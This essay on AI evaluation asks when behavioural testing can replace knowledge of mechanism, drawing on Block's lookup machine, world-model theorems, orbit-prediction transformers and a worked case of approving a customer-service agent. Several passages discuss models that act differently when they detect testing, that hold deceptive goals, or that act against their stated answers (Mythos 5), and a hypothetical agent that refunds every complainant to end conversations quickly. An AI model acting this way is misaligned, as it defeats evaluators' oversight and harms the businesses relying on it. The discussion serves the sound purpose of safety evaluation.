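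### Conditions for relying on behavior

An evaluator can ignore mechanism when every explanation that fits the evidence supports the same decision. Skalse and colleagues applied this criterion to reward data. The clearest case is a claim about behavior itself. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot gives out passwords without knowing why it does so. But the scorer has to measure the behavior that the claim names. *Position* rescored identical responses from models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training. The measured rate of misbehavior ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged the responses and whether borderline scores counted.

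A single failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something. An agent that deletes a customer's files is not perfectly safe, even if nobody can explain why it deleted them. But the failure must be real, not a fault in the test software, and it must contradict the claim. One failure in 3,000 tests does not refute a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, which would produce about three.

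Sometimes an evaluator can test every input. The networks that add numbers modulo 59 have only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. A model that sorts insurance claims using five fields with ten options each has 100,000 possible inputs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the evaluator can test them all and has no behavior left to infer. Testing each input once is not enough if anything else affects the output. If the model also remembers the previous claim, for example, the evaluator has to test all ten billion pairs of claims.

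When there are too many inputs to list, random testing can still limit the average failure rate, whatever the mechanism. If n random tests produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, as long as real inputs come from the same distribution as the tests and the system cannot distinguish tests from use. A new kind of customer could break the first condition, and an unusual prompt format could break the second. One way to protect the second is to let the model do its real job and randomly choose which conversations to examine afterward, since the model cannot respond to a choice that hasn't been made yet. But any harm in those conversations has already happened, so this method suits work in which mistakes have minor consequences.

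### A machine that looks up its answers

When these conditions fail, an evaluator may not be able to infer the mechanism from behavior alone. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect behavior leaves an important question about mechanism open. He was criticizing the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This view refines Alan Turing's test, in which a judge reads typed replies and tries to tell a machine from a person.

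Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense, and a machine that stores the list. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and returns its second sentence, B. When the person then types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. The machine always replies sensibly, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

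The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to store. Block assumes for the sake of argument that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if it is logically possible for an unintelligent machine to meet it. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber instead calculated how much information physics would allow such a machine to store and how fast the machine could retrieve it. According to his summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the machine could not pass a test longer than a few seconds.

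Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block asks what intelligence is and Shieber asks which machines could exist. Shieber's question is closer to an evaluator's. A language model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, so it cannot store a separate answer for each of the 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. If it does well on questions drawn at random from an enormous range, it must be computing most of its answers from something more compact than a table of answers. This inference fails if the model saw the test questions in training, since 3,000 memorized answers would fill very little of its storage.

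The argument from size also rules out only one kind of mechanism. Block describes another machine that predicts a person's replies by simulating every particle in their body. It may need no more equipment to run for a year than for an hour, so longer tests would not rule it out in the same way. Block adds that anyone who includes a limit on computing resources in the definition of intelligence has conceded that internal processing matters. An evaluator can accept this, because limits on memory and time are evidence about mechanism, and combining them with behavior supports conclusions that behavior alone would not.

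Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, treat two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of later inputs. Under this definition, two systems with the same complete behavior have the same pattern of states and transitions. For example, a turnstile that opens after two coins must distinguish having received no coins from having received one, whether it uses gears, a program or a lookup table. Complete behavior determines which histories a system has to tell apart, but not how it does so. Kanai and Ma add interventions on internal states to distinguish a lookup table from a system that calculates its answers.

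Behavior constrains goals and beliefs even less. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the behavior of any system with inputs and outputs is optimal for some combination of a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, and generally for several. Some combinations are trivial. If a system believes nothing it does can affect its success, any behavior is optimal for any goal. An evaluator who infers a model's goal from its actions therefore has to make assumptions about the model's beliefs.

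### What capable agents must contain

Some theorems let us infer something about an agent's knowledge from its behavior, if it performs well enough in enough situations. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned what causes what.

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and a barometer's needle is usually low before rain. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of rain stays the same, so an agent that still chooses correctly will ignore the needle. If low needles caused rain, the agent would take the umbrella. An observer can therefore infer the direction of cause and effect from the agent's choices after the intervention, which might not be possible from records of needles and rain alone.

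The agent's choices also reveal probabilities. Suppose the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 50%. Someone who controls the weather tells the agent they will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. If the agent always chooses correctly and starts taking the umbrella when q passes 0.375, then p must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

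The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the outcome, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.
- The best decision depends on the environment.
- The agent chooses well under every mixture of local interventions, which set or shift a variable without regard to the others.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which some cause of the outcome never affects its average value.

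If the agent always makes the best possible choice, its choices are enough to recover the causal relations and probabilities for everything that affects the outcome. If its choices are slightly worse than the best, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to the shortfall. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

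Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about an agent that pursues many goals in an unchanging environment. They define a world model as an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They recover this estimate from the agent by offering it choices between pairs of goals.

For example, a robot must try to pick up a part 100 times, using the same action each time so that it can't fail on purpose. One goal is to turn left first and then succeed at most k times, and the other is to turn right first and then succeed more than k times. If each attempt works with probability 0.7, the best robot turns right when k is 69 or less and left when k is 70 or more. An observer can therefore estimate the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches.

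The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, with fixed probabilities and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random. For every goal made up of at most n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.075 when n is 101 and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. An agent that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. But Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent need not contain any of this information if it pursues only goals for the next step.

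Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average when the agents did well on most long goals, even though they failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their environment, and showed that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

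These theorems are about the information in an agent's behavior, not the steps that produce it. The method of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same world model from a lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and situation. They acknowledge they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan. The main assumption is also hard to check, because an evaluator has to know the environment to work out how well the best possible agent would do. And an evaluator cannot tell from a world model which goals an agent will pursue when nobody assigns it one, because an honest agent and a deceptive one with the same abilities would both need to know how the world works.

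### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, but the model does not seem to have learned the law behind its data.

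They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they gave the model 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

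The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. They took models trained to predict legal moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to have kept the information they needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest.

These results are consistent with the theorems. The orbit model only had to predict undisturbed orbits, not cope with interventions or pursue goals. The two groups also mean different things by "world model". Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of what will happen next, and the orbit model has a very good one for ordinary orbits. Vafa and colleagues ask whether a model generalizes from the masses, positions and velocities that Newton's law uses. A model can predict without doing so, as Johannes Kepler described the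 planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

Vafa and colleagues' test is behavioral, since they retrain the model and look at its new outputs. It shows that the model did not readily learn Newton's law from a limited set of forces, but not what the model was computing instead. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's internal representations and found a likely part of the explanation. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the coordinates from the tokens' internal representations, R² was only 0.86. A model that represents positions this inaccurately would have trouble calculating distances, let alone forces.

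Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time Δt,

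next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends on the current position.

On an undisturbed orbit, both methods can give the same predictions. But if a collision knocks the planet into a new orbit, a model that uses Newton's method needs only two positions after the collision to predict the next one. A model that fits an ellipse to a long history will make errors because that history includes points from the old orbit.

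### Differences that never change a prediction

A difference in mechanism may not matter if it never changes a prediction. In an online discussion of the cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step XOR calculation with a lookup table, a reader suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1 to show that the transcoder and the original network could give different outputs. The reader considered a wrong account of the mechanism a problem only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

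Two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. For a reader who cares only about wrong predictions, agreement in behavior is enough.

The suggested test could start with a = 3, b = −1, and c and d both equal to 1. The original network then computes e = 3 and i = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. If a were 1, i would be zero. The transcoder was trained only on the 16 ordinary inputs, which don't determine what it should return when a is 3.

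The disagreement shrinks if "prediction" covers more than the outputs for given inputs, such as running time. As with the two sorting programs, the two multiplication methods could behave differently under a short deadline, because repeated addition needs about a million steps to multiply 1,000,000 by itself and the school method needs far fewer.

Two systems that agree on all inputs may also stop agreeing if someone changes them. The networks f and g stopped agreeing after retraining, as did the XOR network and its transcoder after an edit. An evaluator who expects a customer to fine-tune a model can fine-tune a copy in the same way and test it, but the results apply only to that fine-tuning. The evaluator needs to know something about the model's internals to predict what editing an internal state will do.

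It seems that an evaluator concerned only with safety can ignore a difference in mechanism if it would never change an output under any input, deadline, retraining or edit that could occur. The same is true of a choice between explanations that fit one network equally well. The difference in mechanism would still matter to someone asking how the system works. If consciousness depends on how a system produces its behavior, as Kanai and Ma suppose, then one of two systems with identical behavior might be conscious and the other not.

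Nobody can test a large model on every input and after every possible change. Knowing that an account of its mechanism is wrong is therefore a reason to distrust that account's predictions, even before finding one that fails.

### Approving a customer-service model

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their orders, while employees handle all refunds and account changes. An evaluator tests the model on 3,000 recent questions, drawn at random from different customers, and finds no serious errors. The shop asks for approval to keep using the model for the same job.

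The test record supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000. If the shop receives 200,000 questions a month, that could still mean up to 200 serious errors. This may be acceptable if the worst error is a wrong delivery date, which an employee can correct, but it is not acceptable if the model might reveal another customer's address. In that case, the evaluator would want many more tests or, better, software that keeps other customers' data away from the model.

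The evaluator should also confirm that the shop will use the same version of the model with the same instructions, and that test questions look just like real ones. After approval, someone should regularly check a random sample of real conversations, since customers' questions will change. These checks don't require knowing how the model produces its answers.

The shop then asks to run the same model as an autonomous agent that issues refunds, changes accounts and orders stock, working for hours without supervision. The test record contains no refunds, so it gives no upper bound on how often the agent would issue a wrong one. The agent's inputs will also differ from those in the test, because each action affects what it sees next. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If the agent made a serious error in just one step in 1,000, a task with 200 independent steps would go wrong 18% of the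 time.

The old tests also could not distinguish between some goals that now matter. One model might try to solve customers' problems correctly, while another might do whatever ends a conversation soonest. Both might give polite, accurate answers while employees control refunds. Once the models control refunds, the second might refund everyone who complains. Asking a model what it would do is unreliable, because a model can act against its own answers, as Mythos 5 did.

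A better test would give the model a simulated refund system and customers who demand refunds they are not owed. If the model pays them, the evaluator can reject the request without knowing why it paid. If it refuses, the refusal is evidence against the goal of ending conversations quickly, but the model may still behave differently when the money is real. The evaluator could make the simulation more realistic and compare the model's behavior with and without signs that it is being tested.

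The shop could also start with a limited trial in which the agent issues refunds of up to £20 and employees approve anything larger. Software that the agent cannot change would cap its total refunds each day. The trial would provide a record of the relevant behavior in real use, and the limits would keep losses from mistakes small.

Unlimited autonomy would require confidence about situations that neither the tests nor the trial covered, and *Position* recommends causal-mechanistic evidence for safety arguments of this kind. Researchers can sometimes show that a particular internal feature affects a particular behavior, but they can't yet show from a model's internals that it will act well in general. The evaluator should therefore approve the original job, allow the limited trial of refunds if the simulated tests go well, and refuse unlimited autonomy for now.
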